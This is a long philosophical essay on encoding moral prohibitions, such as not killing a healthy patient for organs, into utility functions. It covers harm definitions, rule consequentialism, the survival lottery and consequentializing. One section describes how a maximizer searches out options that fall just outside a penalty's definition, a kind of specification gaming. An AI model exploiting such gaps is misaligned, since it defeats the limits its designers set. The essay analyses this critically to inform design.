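When λ is above 4, the function gives the right answer in Transplant only if the default is to leave the patient alone. "Do nothing" is also a good default in Rescue, but in Withheld Cure it lets the surgeon withhold the antibiotic. The default in Rescue could also be to treat the first patient to arrive, since in Foot's original case the doctors are about to give him the drug when the five come in.

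Richens and colleagues let whoever uses the definition choose the default, and their examples show how obligations guide that choice. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, she doesn't harm him, because she had no duty to. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for a set, she harms him by withholding it. To choose a default for the surgeon, we therefore have to know already that he owes his patient the antibiotic but doesn't owe that patient's organs to the five who need them, which is the question the function was supposed to help answer.

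Risky Surgery limits λ even when the default is obvious. Without the operation, half the patients survive. With it, 80% survive, but 10% die who would otherwise have lived. The operation scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so operating scores higher only if λ is below 3. Protecting the healthy patient in Transplant requires λ to be above 4. With one λ for both cases, maximising the function would mean either taking his organs or withholding an operation that cuts mortality from 50% to 20%.

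The formula can also fail when there is a second potential killer. Suppose that if the surgeon refrains, a colleague will kill the healthy patient for the same organs a moment later. The patient would then have died under the default too, so by the formula the surgeon does him no harm. Richens and colleagues allow the modeler to ignore certain causal paths. If we ignore the surgeon's effect on his colleague, the patient would have lived and the harm is 1.

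But the modeler then has to decide which paths to ignore. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have identical causal models. Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented torture, because they judge that the thief harmed Bob in the morally relevant sense and Alice did not.

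### Default utilities and forced organ donation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. An action x with result o harms someone if

- u(o) < d, and
- for some alternative x′ and result o′, doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

A test for causation can hold other facts at their actual values. This solves the problem of the second killer, a colleague who would otherwise have killed the patient, without anyone having to choose a causal path. The colleague didn't in fact kill the patient, so we hold that fixed and find that the patient would have lived if the surgeon had refrained.

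Richens and colleagues reply that this method counts some harmless choices as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him. A penalty on harm would then apply to the officer for not attempting a hopeless rescue.

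Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d. They suggest that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They consider this flexibility an advantage because people who disagree about harm can say exactly what they disagree about.

Their follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the harm as

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

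using whichever alternative makes it largest. It then applies the idea to Transplant, under the name "forced organ donation". Billy, a healthy man, is walking past a hospital where five patients need organs. If the default is that all six "continue in their current state of health", the paper concludes, taking Billy's organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one. The hospital should therefore leave him alone if it wants to minimize harm.

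That conclusion depends on what the patients' current health is worth. Suppose being healthy is worth 1, being dead is worth 0, and needing a transplant is worth s. If the hospital leaves Billy alone, each of the five patients falls from s to 0, which an operation would have prevented. By the formula, the hospital harms each of them by s, for a total of 5s. Taking Billy's organs causes a harm of 1. Leaving him alone therefore causes less harm only if s is below 0.2, and it harms no one only if s is 0.

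Another example in the paper makes a higher default look reasonable. Beckers and colleagues criticize Richens's team for using "no treatment" as the default when comparing medicines, because a doctor who treated nobody would then cause no harm. Since effective treatments exist, they prefer being cured as the default. Transplants are effective treatments too, so if being cured is the default for the five, leaving Billy alone causes a harm of 5, and minimizing harm means killing him.

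They could answer that patients can expect to receive available medicine but not another person's organs. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on Billy's right to his organs. Rescue also shows why the default can't be low for everyone who is seriously ill. If the default is 0 for all six patients in Rescue, giving the drug to five, to one or to nobody causes no harm, so a function that minimizes harm ranks saving nobody as highly as saving five.

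The paper also suggests protecting Billy by adding a penalty α when a small group suffers disproportionately. The penalty applies if the group's average harm exceeds everyone's average harm by more than a set amount β. Suppose β is 0.5 and the default is that all six are healthy. Taking Billy's organs harms him by 1 and the six by an average of 1/6, so it incurs the penalty. Leaving him alone harms each of the other five by 1 and the six by an average of 5/6, so it does not. The total is 1 + α for operating and 5 for refraining, so any α above 4 protects Billy.

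In Rescue, the figures are the same. The patient who would otherwise miss out on the drug corresponds to Billy, and the function gives him the whole dose while the other five die. The group penalty depends only on how the harm is distributed, so it can't distinguish killing someone from saving a larger group.

Later papers keep the comparison with a baseline but define the baseline differently. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses what a human expert would have predicted without software. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts a default utility, which can vary with context, as a starting point for safety specifications.

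*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed default by comparing two actions directly. If one action is better on average, its harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under it than under the other. The modeler no longer has to choose a default, but the harm rate lacks the information that choice supplied, so saving the five has the same harm rate, one in six, in Transplant, Switch and Rescue.

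### How a maximizer uses the edge of a definition

A person can follow a vague prohibition fairly well by staying away from doubtful cases, but a maximizer compares the scores of all its options, including the doubtful ones. In Transplant, refraining scores 1 and an ordinary killing scores 5 − k. If the definition doesn't cover some way of using the patient's death, that option scores 5 and the maximizer chooses it, however large k is, because the penalty doesn't apply to it.

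The surgeon can evade a penalty on killing by withholding an antibiotic and letting the patient die. If the penalty applies to intended deaths, he can say that he wanted only the organs. If it applies to creating new threats, he can redirect an existing one. Suppose a runaway equipment cart is rolling towards the five patients who need organs. They would still die of their illnesses if he stopped it, so he turns it onto the healthy patient and takes the organs.

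A definition can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of the possible ways to bring about a useful death, and the surgeon can think of 300 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one escapes the penalty is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A surgeon who picked a method at random would avoid the penalty only 1% of the time, but a maximizer would look for a method that avoids it and find one 95% of the time.

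Richens and colleagues found a milder effect in a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that produced the greatest average improvement, a lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%. A utility function that ignores harm still picks the higher dose, because it counts the extra improvement but not the extra harm. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A penalty for killing would likewise not count deaths that fall just outside its definition of killing.

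We could make the boundary less sharp by multiplying the penalty by q, the probability that an act is of the prohibited kind. Withholding the antibiotic then scores 5 − qk, which is below 1 only if k exceeds 4/q. If we think there is a one-in-ten chance that withholding it counts, k must be above 40. But with a penalty that large, the function also ranks turning the trolley in Switch below letting it run, unless we are at least 90% sure that turning it doesn't count.

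## Judging rules and policies instead of single acts

A penalty for killing requires a definition of killing, and a surgeon who maximizes utility will look for gaps in that definition. Another approach drops the penalty and measures only survivors or total well-being, but scores the rules surgeons might follow instead of each operation. The surgeon then finds and follows the rule with the best results.

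### Rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if the best set of rules forbids it. The economist John Harsanyi defended the view in the 1970s and 1980s, and the philosopher Brad Hooker set out a detailed version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Hooker's version works roughly like this:

1. Choose a measure of good, such as total well-being with some extra weight for the worst off.
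2. List the possible codes of rules.
3. Estimate how much good each code would do if about 90% of people in each new generation accepted it. Include the cost of teaching the code, the mistakes people would make in applying it, and how they would behave if they knew that others accepted it.
4. Pick the code with the highest expected value.
5. Judge each act by that code, even when breaking it would do more good on that occasion.

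Harsanyi was more interested in coordination than in teaching. He imagined that everyone who accepts the theory commits to the same rule, and asked which shared rule would do the most good. In one of his examples, a voter who considers only the effect of his own vote may stay home because it probably won't decide the outcome. But if all like-minded voters do the same, a measure they all want will fail.

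Under either version, "surgeons may kill patients for organs" scores badly. Suppose Americans accepted this rule, and surgeons killed 1,000 patients a year under it, saving five people each time, for a net gain of 4,000 lives. Fear of doctors would outweigh that gain if it caused even one extra death a year for every 85,000 Americans. For a single secret killing, we multiply such deaths by the chance of discovery. For a rule that nearly everybody accepts, we count them in full, because nearly everybody would know about it.

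Judging rules instead of single acts also works well in the other test cases. If doctors always give scarce drugs to the larger group, most people's chances improve and nobody has a reason to avoid hospitals. A rule of turning trolleys towards fewer people also improves most people's chances. If people always killed when a villain demanded it, that would encourage villains to make threats, so the best code would probably forbid the killing in Prevention.

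J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship". If rules matter only because they do good, he asked, why follow one when breaking it would do more good? Hooker replies that his theory doesn't start from an aim of maximizing the good. He accepts the theory because it fits our confident moral judgments and explains what they have in common. His position is coherent, but it means the surgeon no longer decides what to do by maximizing the utility function. We use the function to choose a moral code, and the surgeon follows that code even though fewer people survive.

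### The collapse objection

Compare two rules that the code might contain:

- **Rule A:** Never kill a patient for organs.
- **Rule B:** Never kill a patient for organs, unless nobody will ever find out and the killing saves more lives than it costs.

If surgeons followed both rules perfectly, and s secret opportunities like Thomson's came up each year, Rule B would save 4s more lives a year than Rule A. So B seems to be the better rule, and it requires Thomson's surgeon to operate. The same reasoning supports an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good. Once the code contains all these exceptions, it requires the same acts as "do whatever has the best consequences", and rule consequentialism has collapsed into act consequentialism. David Lyons developed an argument of this kind in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965).

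Hooker answers that we should score a code by what happens when people accept it, not by what happens when they follow it perfectly. Most people have to learn the code as children, and a code with thousands of exceptions would take far longer to teach, if they could learn it at all. People also misjudge exceptions, especially when they stand to gain. And they would trust each other less if they knew everyone was ready to break a promise, or kill, whenever doing so seemed slightly better overall.

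The difficulty of teaching Rule B is a weak objection to it, because it is only one clause longer than Rule A and medical students learn far more complicated rules. Mistakes are a stronger objection, since surgeons who accept Rule B will sometimes wrongly think that a killing will stay secret. The most serious objection is the loss of trust. Even if each killing is hidden, patients know the rule, so every patient knows that his surgeon will kill him if that would save enough others and nobody would find out.

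This answer works only if the rule is public. If a dozen surgeons secretly accepted Rule B while everyone else believed in Rule A, patients would have no reason to lose trust. Hooker excludes this case by comparing only codes that nearly everyone accepts. Someone who wanted a morality that people could share and defend to each other would accept that restriction, but someone who cared only about the number of survivors would have no reason to.

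Hooker's code also contains a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Five deaths in one hospital presumably don't count as a disaster, but a million deaths would. The code therefore has a threshold, as a finite penalty does, although Hooker doesn't need to give an exact number.

### Policies that other people can predict

A surgeon deciding what to do tonight can object that he isn't choosing a code for society. His decision won't change which rules other people accept, so he can ask why it should matter to him what would happen if everyone accepted Rule B.

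*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, answers this with a different decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an option by what it would cause, so it favors killing the patient if the surgeon is confident of keeping it secret. Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, treats a choice as the result of a decision method that other people can also reason about. It counts the consequences of the method producing that choice, including how people behave once they have worked out what the choice must be.

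Applied to Transplant, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the theory recommends killing a patient whenever the surgeon can keep it secret.
2. People who understand the theory can work this out, even if they never find evidence of a killing.
3. They conclude that they would be in danger in any hospital where surgeons follow the theory, and they stay away.
4. Recommending the killing therefore costs more lives than it saves, so the theory recommends against it.

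We can put this in numbers. Let m be the number of secret opportunities each year, q the share of the public who work out the policy, and D the number of people who would die each year from avoiding hospitals if everyone worked it out. If these deaths rise in proportion to q, a policy of killing in secret has a yearly net value of

4m − qD.

If m is 100 and D is 10,000, the policy causes more deaths than it prevents once more than 4% of the public have worked out that it exists. Hiding each operation better doesn't help, because people can predict the policy without discovering any of the killings.

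A commenter on the post described a friend, a gay social worker whose clients include gay men with HIV. At clubs, the social worker sometimes sees one of his own friends go home with a client, and he can't warn the friend without breaking confidentiality. If people thought social workers did this even to save lives, they would stop getting tested. The policy of silence is probably worth keeping, although a warning on any one evening might prevent an infection.

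### What the argument assumes about prediction

The post advises asking what happens if "everyone at least as smart as me deduces that I would do X". This is a strong assumption. Patients have to be able to work out how the surgeon decides, and their expectations have to depend on what he would really do, so that they stay away if he would kill and come in if he wouldn't.

Ordinary patients know nothing about their surgeon's decision theory and judge him by the reputation of doctors in general, which formed long before he faced this choice. If they would trust him equally under either policy, q is zero for both. The policy of killing in secret is then worth 4m, and scoring policies leads to the same choice as scoring single acts.

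The post replies in a footnote that no human being could plausibly have the kind of advantage over others that would make the killing worthwhile. This claim is easier to believe about thousands of surgeons who all reason alike than about one surgeon with unusual views. The post adds that even a surgeon with such an advantage would refuse if he followed updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that does best across all the situations he might have faced. He would refuse for the sake of possible worlds in which people suspect doctors of having this advantage, and someone who wants to save the five patients may find that a strange reason to let them die.

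The post also claims, without proof, that valuing all the consequences and using a good decision theory does at least as well as any particular set of moral rules. This may be true if "does well" means having good consequences. But people who think the surgeon must not kill usually object to what he does to the patient, and may not accept that standard.

### A law allowing police to seize organs

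Another commenter imagined a law that allows the police to kill anyone whose organs could save five or more patients, and to find suitable people through genetic databases. The killings would not be secret, and nobody would have a reason to avoid hospitals, because seeing a doctor would not change anyone's risk. If secret killings are wrong only because people would stay away from doctors, this law should be acceptable. The commenter thought it kept most of what disturbs people about Transplant.

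Others replied that the law would cause different problems. People would refuse genetic tests, hide from the police, or neglect their health so that nobody would want their organs, and might even infect themselves with HIV. The government could kill anyone it disliked if it found five matching recipients. The commenter then removed the government from the example, and someone else suggested having an incorruptible machine select and kill people.

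These replies are convincing about any law that a real government might pass. But better design could reduce each cost until the policy saved lives overall. One participant said he would then vote for it, if people could judge the small risk correctly and not live in fear. Another reply, that people deeply value autonomy, comes closer to the ordinary objection. Yet if autonomy counts only as one more thing people value, saving enough lives will outweigh it.

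The post assumes that people would mind. It concedes that its argument is open to the objection that they might not, and its writer admits to having no idea how our moral intuitions should apply to such a world.

### The survival lottery

John Harris had already described a fairer policy of this kind in *The Survival Lottery* in 1975. He imagined two dying patients: Y, who needs a heart, and Z, who needs lungs. They point out that doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person, A. They accept that it is wrong to kill the innocent, but argue that they are innocent too and that letting them die merely favors the lucky over the unlucky.

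Y and Z don't want doctors to choose the victims, so they propose a lottery in which everyone gets a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer picks a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill that person and use the organs.

Suppose organ failure would otherwise kill a fraction r of the population each year, and each person killed supplies organs for five others. To save everyone with organ failure, the lottery must kill a fraction x such that

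5x = r, so x = r/5.

Everyone's risk of dying falls from r to r/5. In a population of a million where organ failure kills 1,000 people a year, the figures are:

| | No lottery | Five saved per donor | Two saved per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from organ failure | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths from the lottery | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

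The gain would be smaller because transplants don't always save the recipient. At the American survival rates used earlier, about 1.3 of every five recipients would die within five years. With those deaths included, the total risk would be about 0.46r, still less than half the original risk.

If the rest of a person's life is worth w, the lottery reduces each person's expected loss from rw to rw/5. Everyone's expected well-being goes up, so any function that ranks policies by expected well-being and accepts Dominance ranks the lottery above no lottery. Allan Gibbard, in *The Prospective Pareto Principle and Equity of Access to Health Care*, used "prospective Pareto principle" for the idea of judging policies by whether they improve everyone's prospects.

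The policy that seemed to protect the healthy patient now gives a reason to kill healthy people. Under the lottery, a surgeon still may not decide on his own to kill Thomson's young man. But if the computer picked the young man's number, the surgeon would have to kill him, even though the young man says no.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same risk of organ failure, or at least doesn't know their own. Someone whose risk is below r/5 does worse under the lottery. Thomson's young man is in excellent health, so his risk this year may well be that low, though he could still gain over his whole life if his risk rises with age. Either way, total expected well-being is higher under the lottery, because the gains to people at high risk outweigh his loss.

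Harris answered several other objections on behalf of Y and Z. People might fear being chosen, but they would be safer than before, and most of us don't worry much about a similar risk on the roads. Y and Z reject the suggestion that doctors should take organs only from people who are already dying, because this would treat the sick as less valuable than the healthy. They also deny that they intend A's death, since they want only a couple of his organs and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. Thomson's surgeon could try the same defense.

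Harris admitted that unscrupulous programmers could misuse the lottery, and that catching unwilling donors would distress everyone involved. He suggested that utilitarians ought to favor the lottery if such problems could be overcome.

### Singer's reply about incentives

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, objected to Harris's lottery on utilitarian grounds, arguing that it would encourage people to neglect their health. He did not object to the killing as such, and he sided with Harris against people who appeal to the sanctity of life.

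Without a lottery, someone who eats too much rich food risks his own heart. With one, he can get a new heart from a healthier person, and his overeating doesn't make the computer any more likely to choose him as a donor. It may even make that less likely, since the lottery would have to exclude people whose organs are in poor condition.

Harris had seen part of this problem and proposed excluding people who caused their own illness, such as heavy smokers with lung cancer. Singer thought nobody could apply that rule fairly, because sugar, eggs, meat, careless driving, dangerous sports and stressful jobs can all contribute to a person's need for a transplant. The state would have to either let careless people benefit at the expense of careful ones or regulate almost every part of life, and Singer imagined that such regulation would let the Mafia profit from illegal cake shops.

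Insurers face the same difficulty and manage it with measures such as no-claims discounts for careful drivers. But people tolerate waste in an insurance scheme more readily when it costs them money than when it raises their chance of being killed. Singer concluded that utilitarians should reject the survival lottery because it would eventually lead to more deaths.

Whether the lottery would increase deaths depends on how much people changed their behavior. If the rate of organ failure rose from r to r′ and each donor still saved five people, everyone's risk of death would be r′/5. The lottery would then increase deaths only if organ failure became more than five times as common. If each donor saved two, organ failure would only have to more than double. Singer didn't estimate the increase, but he predicted a progressive decline in health, which would also leave fewer usable organs in each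 donor.

A smaller lottery would still kill healthy people, but it would mostly avoid Singer's objection if it saved only people with inherited conditions such as cystic fibrosis, which destroys the lungs however carefully someone lives. Everyone else would still suffer the effects of their own bad habits. People might neglect their organs to avoid selection, but few would ruin their health to escape a tiny risk.

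### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The lottery looks attractive because we evaluate it before we know who will be chosen. John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own position. Harsanyi had already proposed a version in which the chooser has an equal chance of being each person affected. Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances, and the people in his version choose more cautiously.

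Psychologists have tested whether Harsanyi's version changes people's moral judgments. Huang and colleagues ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. In the Footbridge experiment, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said whether they would selfishly want the push. They then read the ordinary version and judged whether pushing the man was acceptable. A control group judged the push after reading only the ordinary version. The imagining exercise raised approval of the push.

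The exercise also made people more willing to take oxygen from one patient to save nine, to give money to the more effective of two charities, and to support self-driving cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians. Ladders, a careers website, reported that people in the oxygen experiment also rated taking the oxygen as more moral after the exercise.

An experiment with 735 people tested whether the veil exercise works just by making people do arithmetic or consider other points of view. Participants read about a self-driving car that could kill its one passenger to save nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The control group imagined a nine-in-ten chance, so they also had to think about probabilities and both points of view. The veil group was still more likely to favor saving the pedestrians, which suggests that having an equal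 chance of being each person made the difference.

During the coronavirus pandemic, the same team repeated the method with a case in which a 65-year-old arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and only one ventilator is left. Either patient would live to 80 with it. In an experiment with 414 participants, 66% of the veil group thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the control group. An exact repeat with 1,256 participants found 61% and 53%. The veil exercise had its largest effect on people aged 60 or over, raising approval from about a third to 62%. Both experiments excluded people who failed a comprehension check, and more people failed it in the veil groups, but the difference remained when the researchers included everyone.

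Evidence from other teams is more qualified. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno and colleagues, 2023) found that the veil affected people's judgments in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but that the effect depended on the order in which they learned the details. *Moral Decision Making* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021) reviews the related idea that moral judgments depend on which perspectives people can access.

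The experiments show fairly clearly that thinking about equal chances can shift people towards saving the larger number. They provide less evidence about Transplant. The ventilator case resembles Rescue, since nobody has to kill one patient to treat the other. Footbridge is much closer to Transplant, but most participants opposed the push even after the exercise. None of these cases included a healthy patient who had refused to give up his organs.

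### The person whose number comes up

Someone selected by the lottery can accept all the arithmetic and still object. The lottery gave him a better chance of a long life before the draw, but now he will die if it goes ahead and will very probably live if it doesn't. His earlier gain doesn't compensate him for the life he is about to lose.

Harris thought the most promising objection to the lottery appealed to a right of self-defense. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, someone else may kill me to save two other people, and I might not be willing to accept that. He found the objection paradoxical, because the lottery makes everyone safer, and Y and Z say they have a right to defend themselves too. But self-defense usually means using force against someone who threatens you. The doctors threaten A, but A doesn't threaten Y and Z, whose own organs are failing. In the society Harris imagines, people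 might still regard A as a murderer if he resisted.

In *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve object more generally to relying on everyone's prospects. They argue that if we know what we would choose with full information, we should make that choice now. Whichever number the computer picks, we would face a choice between killing one particular healthy person and letting five others die. If we would refuse to kill that person, whoever it was, we should also refuse before we know who it is.

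A function with a penalty k above 4 gives the same answer. Sparing the person selected ranks higher whichever number comes up, so it also has the higher expected utility before the draw. Such a function sometimes ranks a policy lower even though it improves everyone's prospects. A designer has to choose between a penalty this large and always ranking such improvements higher.

We do seem willing to decide by each person's prospects in some cases where people will die. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 200 fatal reactions, and nobody can tell in advance who will react badly. Each person's risk falls exactly as it does under the lottery with five saved per donor. Many people would accept the vaccine and still reject the lottery, because the vaccine doesn't require a doctor to seize a healthy person and kill him for the benefit of others. But a utility function based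 only on each person's prospects can't take this difference into account.

Singer proposed making the lottery voluntary. People would apply to join a mutual benefit society, and only members would share the risks and benefits. He thought members who fully understood the terms could hardly complain of unfairness if the society later selected them to die. This answers the healthy patient's complaint that he never agreed to the gamble, but a patient can normally withdraw consent to surgery at any time before the anesthetic. If members keep that right, most of those selected will presumably use it, and the society will save few lives. If they give it up when they join, surgeons will have to kill healthy people who refuse, as Thomson's young man does.

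## Whether any prohibition can be written as a utility function

For each repair so far, we chose a formula and then checked what it implied. We can also start with the conclusion that the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient, then assign the outcomes whatever utilities produce that conclusion. Philosophers call this consequentializing.

### The recipe

Take any theory of right and wrong. In each choice, rank the outcome of every option the theory permits above the outcome of every option it forbids. If the theory treats some permitted options as morally better than others, rank their outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Footian Procedure. Here it is for the common verdicts on Transplant and Rescue:

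| Case | Option | Verdict | Survivors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Operate | Forbidden | 5 | 0 |
| Transplant | Refrain | Permitted | 1 | 1 |
| Rescue | Give the drug to the five | Permitted | 5 | 1 |
| Rescue | Give the drug to the one | Forbidden | 1 | 0 |

Someone who maximizes these numbers leaves the healthy patient alone and gives the drug to the five. So a utility function can meet both demands, and we found one without measuring well-being, choosing a penalty or defining killing. Any other numbers in the same order would work too.

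The philosopher James Dreier gave a more informative version in 1993. It counts the features of an act that are relevant under a theory as part of the act's outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, that badness gets lexical priority. The penalty for killing follows this version.

The recipe works on theories that have nothing to do with consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the view that we should do what God wills, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. One outcome then ranks above another if the agent breaks a commandment only in the second. Similar recipes restate consequentialist theories in nonconsequentialist terms. For example, someone could "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes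 pleasure minus pain. If restating one theory in another's terms is this easy, the restatement alone is little evidence for either theory.

### Oddie and Milne's result

The table covers one person making one choice at a time. In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) argue that every moral theory has a suitable ranking, even if the ranking must be the same for everyone. They assume, as Nair explains in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, that there are finitely many people and times, that each person has finitely many options at any time, and that each option has finitely many possible outcomes with definite probabilities. Under these assumptions, whatever a theory requires, permits or forbids, some assignment of values to outcomes yields the same verdicts when everyone maximizes expected value.

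This is consistent with the case of Franz, Hans and Jens, even though any shared ranking there ran in a circle. The circle arises only if the same outcome can appear in more than one man's choice, which never happens if we describe outcomes finely enough. "Hans kills, having had the chance to prevent two murders" is then a different outcome from "Hans kills, while Jens has the chance to prevent two murders", so a utility function can give them different numbers.

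Describing outcomes in more detail also helps with strict lexical priority, which a single number for each outcome can't represent if the descriptions leave out the risks taken. If we count "five survivors after a gamble with someone's life" as a separate outcome, we can give it a lower number than five survivors without a gamble.

Nair thinks the result proves less than it seems to, because Oddie and Milne assume so little about what makes one outcome better than another. The same proof shows that an "anti-consequentialist" theory, on which we always have more reason to do what has the *worse* expected outcome, gives the right verdicts under some ranking of outcomes. But to explain why you shouldn't punch John in the face, this theory would have to rank the outcome in which you don't punch him as worse, and that outcome isn't worse. The proof shows which claims about value a theory needs,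 but not that any of them are true.

Nair then gives a case in which a shared ranking needs a claim that is hard to believe. Two strangers, A and B, have each hired three assassins to kill three people. Each is alone in a room with a button, and the pattern of buttons they push determines how many assassins an automatic email calls off. The table gives the number of murders each will have committed:

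| | B does not push | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A does not push | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
| A pushes | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, if A pushes, A commits one fewer murder and B commits two more. If A must not murder anyone to prevent two murders by somebody else, A should push, and so should B. A ranking they share can imply this only if it ranks the outcome with four murders highest and the outcome with two lowest.

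Nair objects to this ranking using the Unanimity principle, according to which one outcome is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. A and B should both prefer committing one murder each to committing two each, and so should everyone else. The numbers from Oddie and Milne's method still produce the verdict, but they don't measure how good the outcomes are. That may not matter to someone who only wants to control the surgeon's choices, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to justify those choices by saying they lead to the best outcome.

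### Brown's three conditions

Campbell Brown thought philosophers had been too quick to say that every theory can be consequentialized. In LSE Philosophy's interview *Moral Mathematics* (2016), Brown recalls that they usually argued for this by indicating how to convert a few theories, which left open whether the method always works. Brown answers that question with a proof in *Consequentialize This* (2011).

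Let A be a set of possible worlds that person i can choose between, and let R_i(A) be the worlds that a theory permits i to choose. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds always puts the permitted options, and only those, at the top. A theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** R_i(A) = R_j(A). Two people with the same options have the same permissions.
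- **No moral dilemmas:** R_i(A) is never empty. Something is always permitted.
- **Brown's dominance condition:** if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one choice, y is forbidden in every choice that includes x. This has nothing to do with the Dominance principle about well-being.

A theory of rights as constraints is not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world I violate a right and you don't, and in another you violate one and I don't. Given a choice between these worlds, I should choose the second and you should choose the first. No single ranking of the worlds can justify both choices. Giving each person a separate ranking would avoid the problem, but Brown argues that there is then no single good that we should all maximize.

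Brown's result conflicts with Oddie and Milne's only if two people can face a choice between the same worlds. Brown assumes they can, but concedes that real choices may never overlap in this way, in which case agent neutrality would rule nothing out. Nair reports that Oddie and Milne deny that cases like Brown's involve genuine action, and finds their denial implausible.

Absolute prohibitions can break the second condition. Brown's example is a theory of absolute rights in which someone may be unable to avoid violating at least one right. Foot's tram driver is in this position if all killing is forbidden, because he kills one person by steering and five by driving on. A circular ranking could forbid both options by placing each below the other, as Martin Peterson has suggested for dilemmas, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. Dreier argues that a theory with such dilemmas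 is implausible anyway.

For the third condition, Brown uses a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. If we count lives instead of well-being, a rescuer who could save 120, 100 or 80 people may save 100 but not 80. If the options are 100, 80 and 60, the rescuer may save 80, even though saving 100 is still possible. No fixed ranking of the options can produce both verdicts.

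The common verdict on Switch has the same problem. Suppose the passer-by may either turn the trolley or let it run. Now add the option of turning it and shouting a warning that saves a bystander. If he is never required to kill, he may still let the trolley run, but turning it without shouting is now wrong because it needlessly leaves the bystander to die. By Brown's condition, turning it without shouting should then be forbidden whenever he could let the trolley run, including in the original case. We can therefore capture these verdicts with a separate ranking for each choice, but not with one ranking for all of them.

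The surgeon's prohibition in Transplant meets all three conditions if we consider only his choices, if he always has an option that doesn't kill, and if he ranks the permitted options by how many people survive. Brown's limits apply to theories that cover many people, allow dilemmas or make some rescues optional.

### Finding the numbers

Knowing that a function exists doesn't tell us what to do in a case we haven't judged. Suppose the surgeon has never considered Withheld Cure, in which a patient will die unless he gets a cheap antibiotic. To fill in the utility column, the surgeon first needs the entry in the verdict column, which he hoped the function would supply. A formula such as *S − kK* gives an answer in a new case, though the answer may be wrong.

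Verdicts about certain outcomes also leave the size of the numbers open. Suppose one surgeon counts a killing as equal to six lost lives and another counts it as 1,000. Both refuse to kill the healthy patient to save five. Now suppose each could remove organs from a donor who has a 0.9% chance of being alive, and so save three people. The first surgeon's expected gain is

3 − 0.009 × 6 ≈ 2.9,

and the second's is

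3 − 0.009 × 1,000 = −6.

They agree about Transplant and disagree about a donor program, and nothing in the verdict on Transplant tells us who is right.

Lazar, whose account of risky killing used a rising penalty, values consequentializing because it helps with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling his interest "purely instrumental". He takes a non-consequentialist theory's verdicts under perfect information, builds a ranking from them, and uses decision theory to work out what the theory implies when information is imperfect. This can produce verdicts that were not among those he started with. But the theory has to specify how strong each reason is as well as which acts are permitted, and Lazar has to assume that expected utility is the right way to extend a prohibition to risks.

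### Triviality

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. Andrew Schroeder, separates whether we can consequentialize a theory from whether we should. One worry is that consequentializing makes consequentialism empty. If a ranking of outcomes can fit any verdicts, "do what has the best outcome" seems to mean only "do what is right", which doesn't help a surgeon who asks what is right.

Brown answers that consequentialism still makes a claim that could be false. He compares "the good" to phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists defined as the substance released when things burn. The statement "the substance released in burning is released in burning" is false, though it sounds trivial, because no such substance exists. Similarly, "we ought to maximize the thing we ought to maximize" is true only if there is exactly one such thing, and theories that break one of the three conditions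 imply that there isn't.

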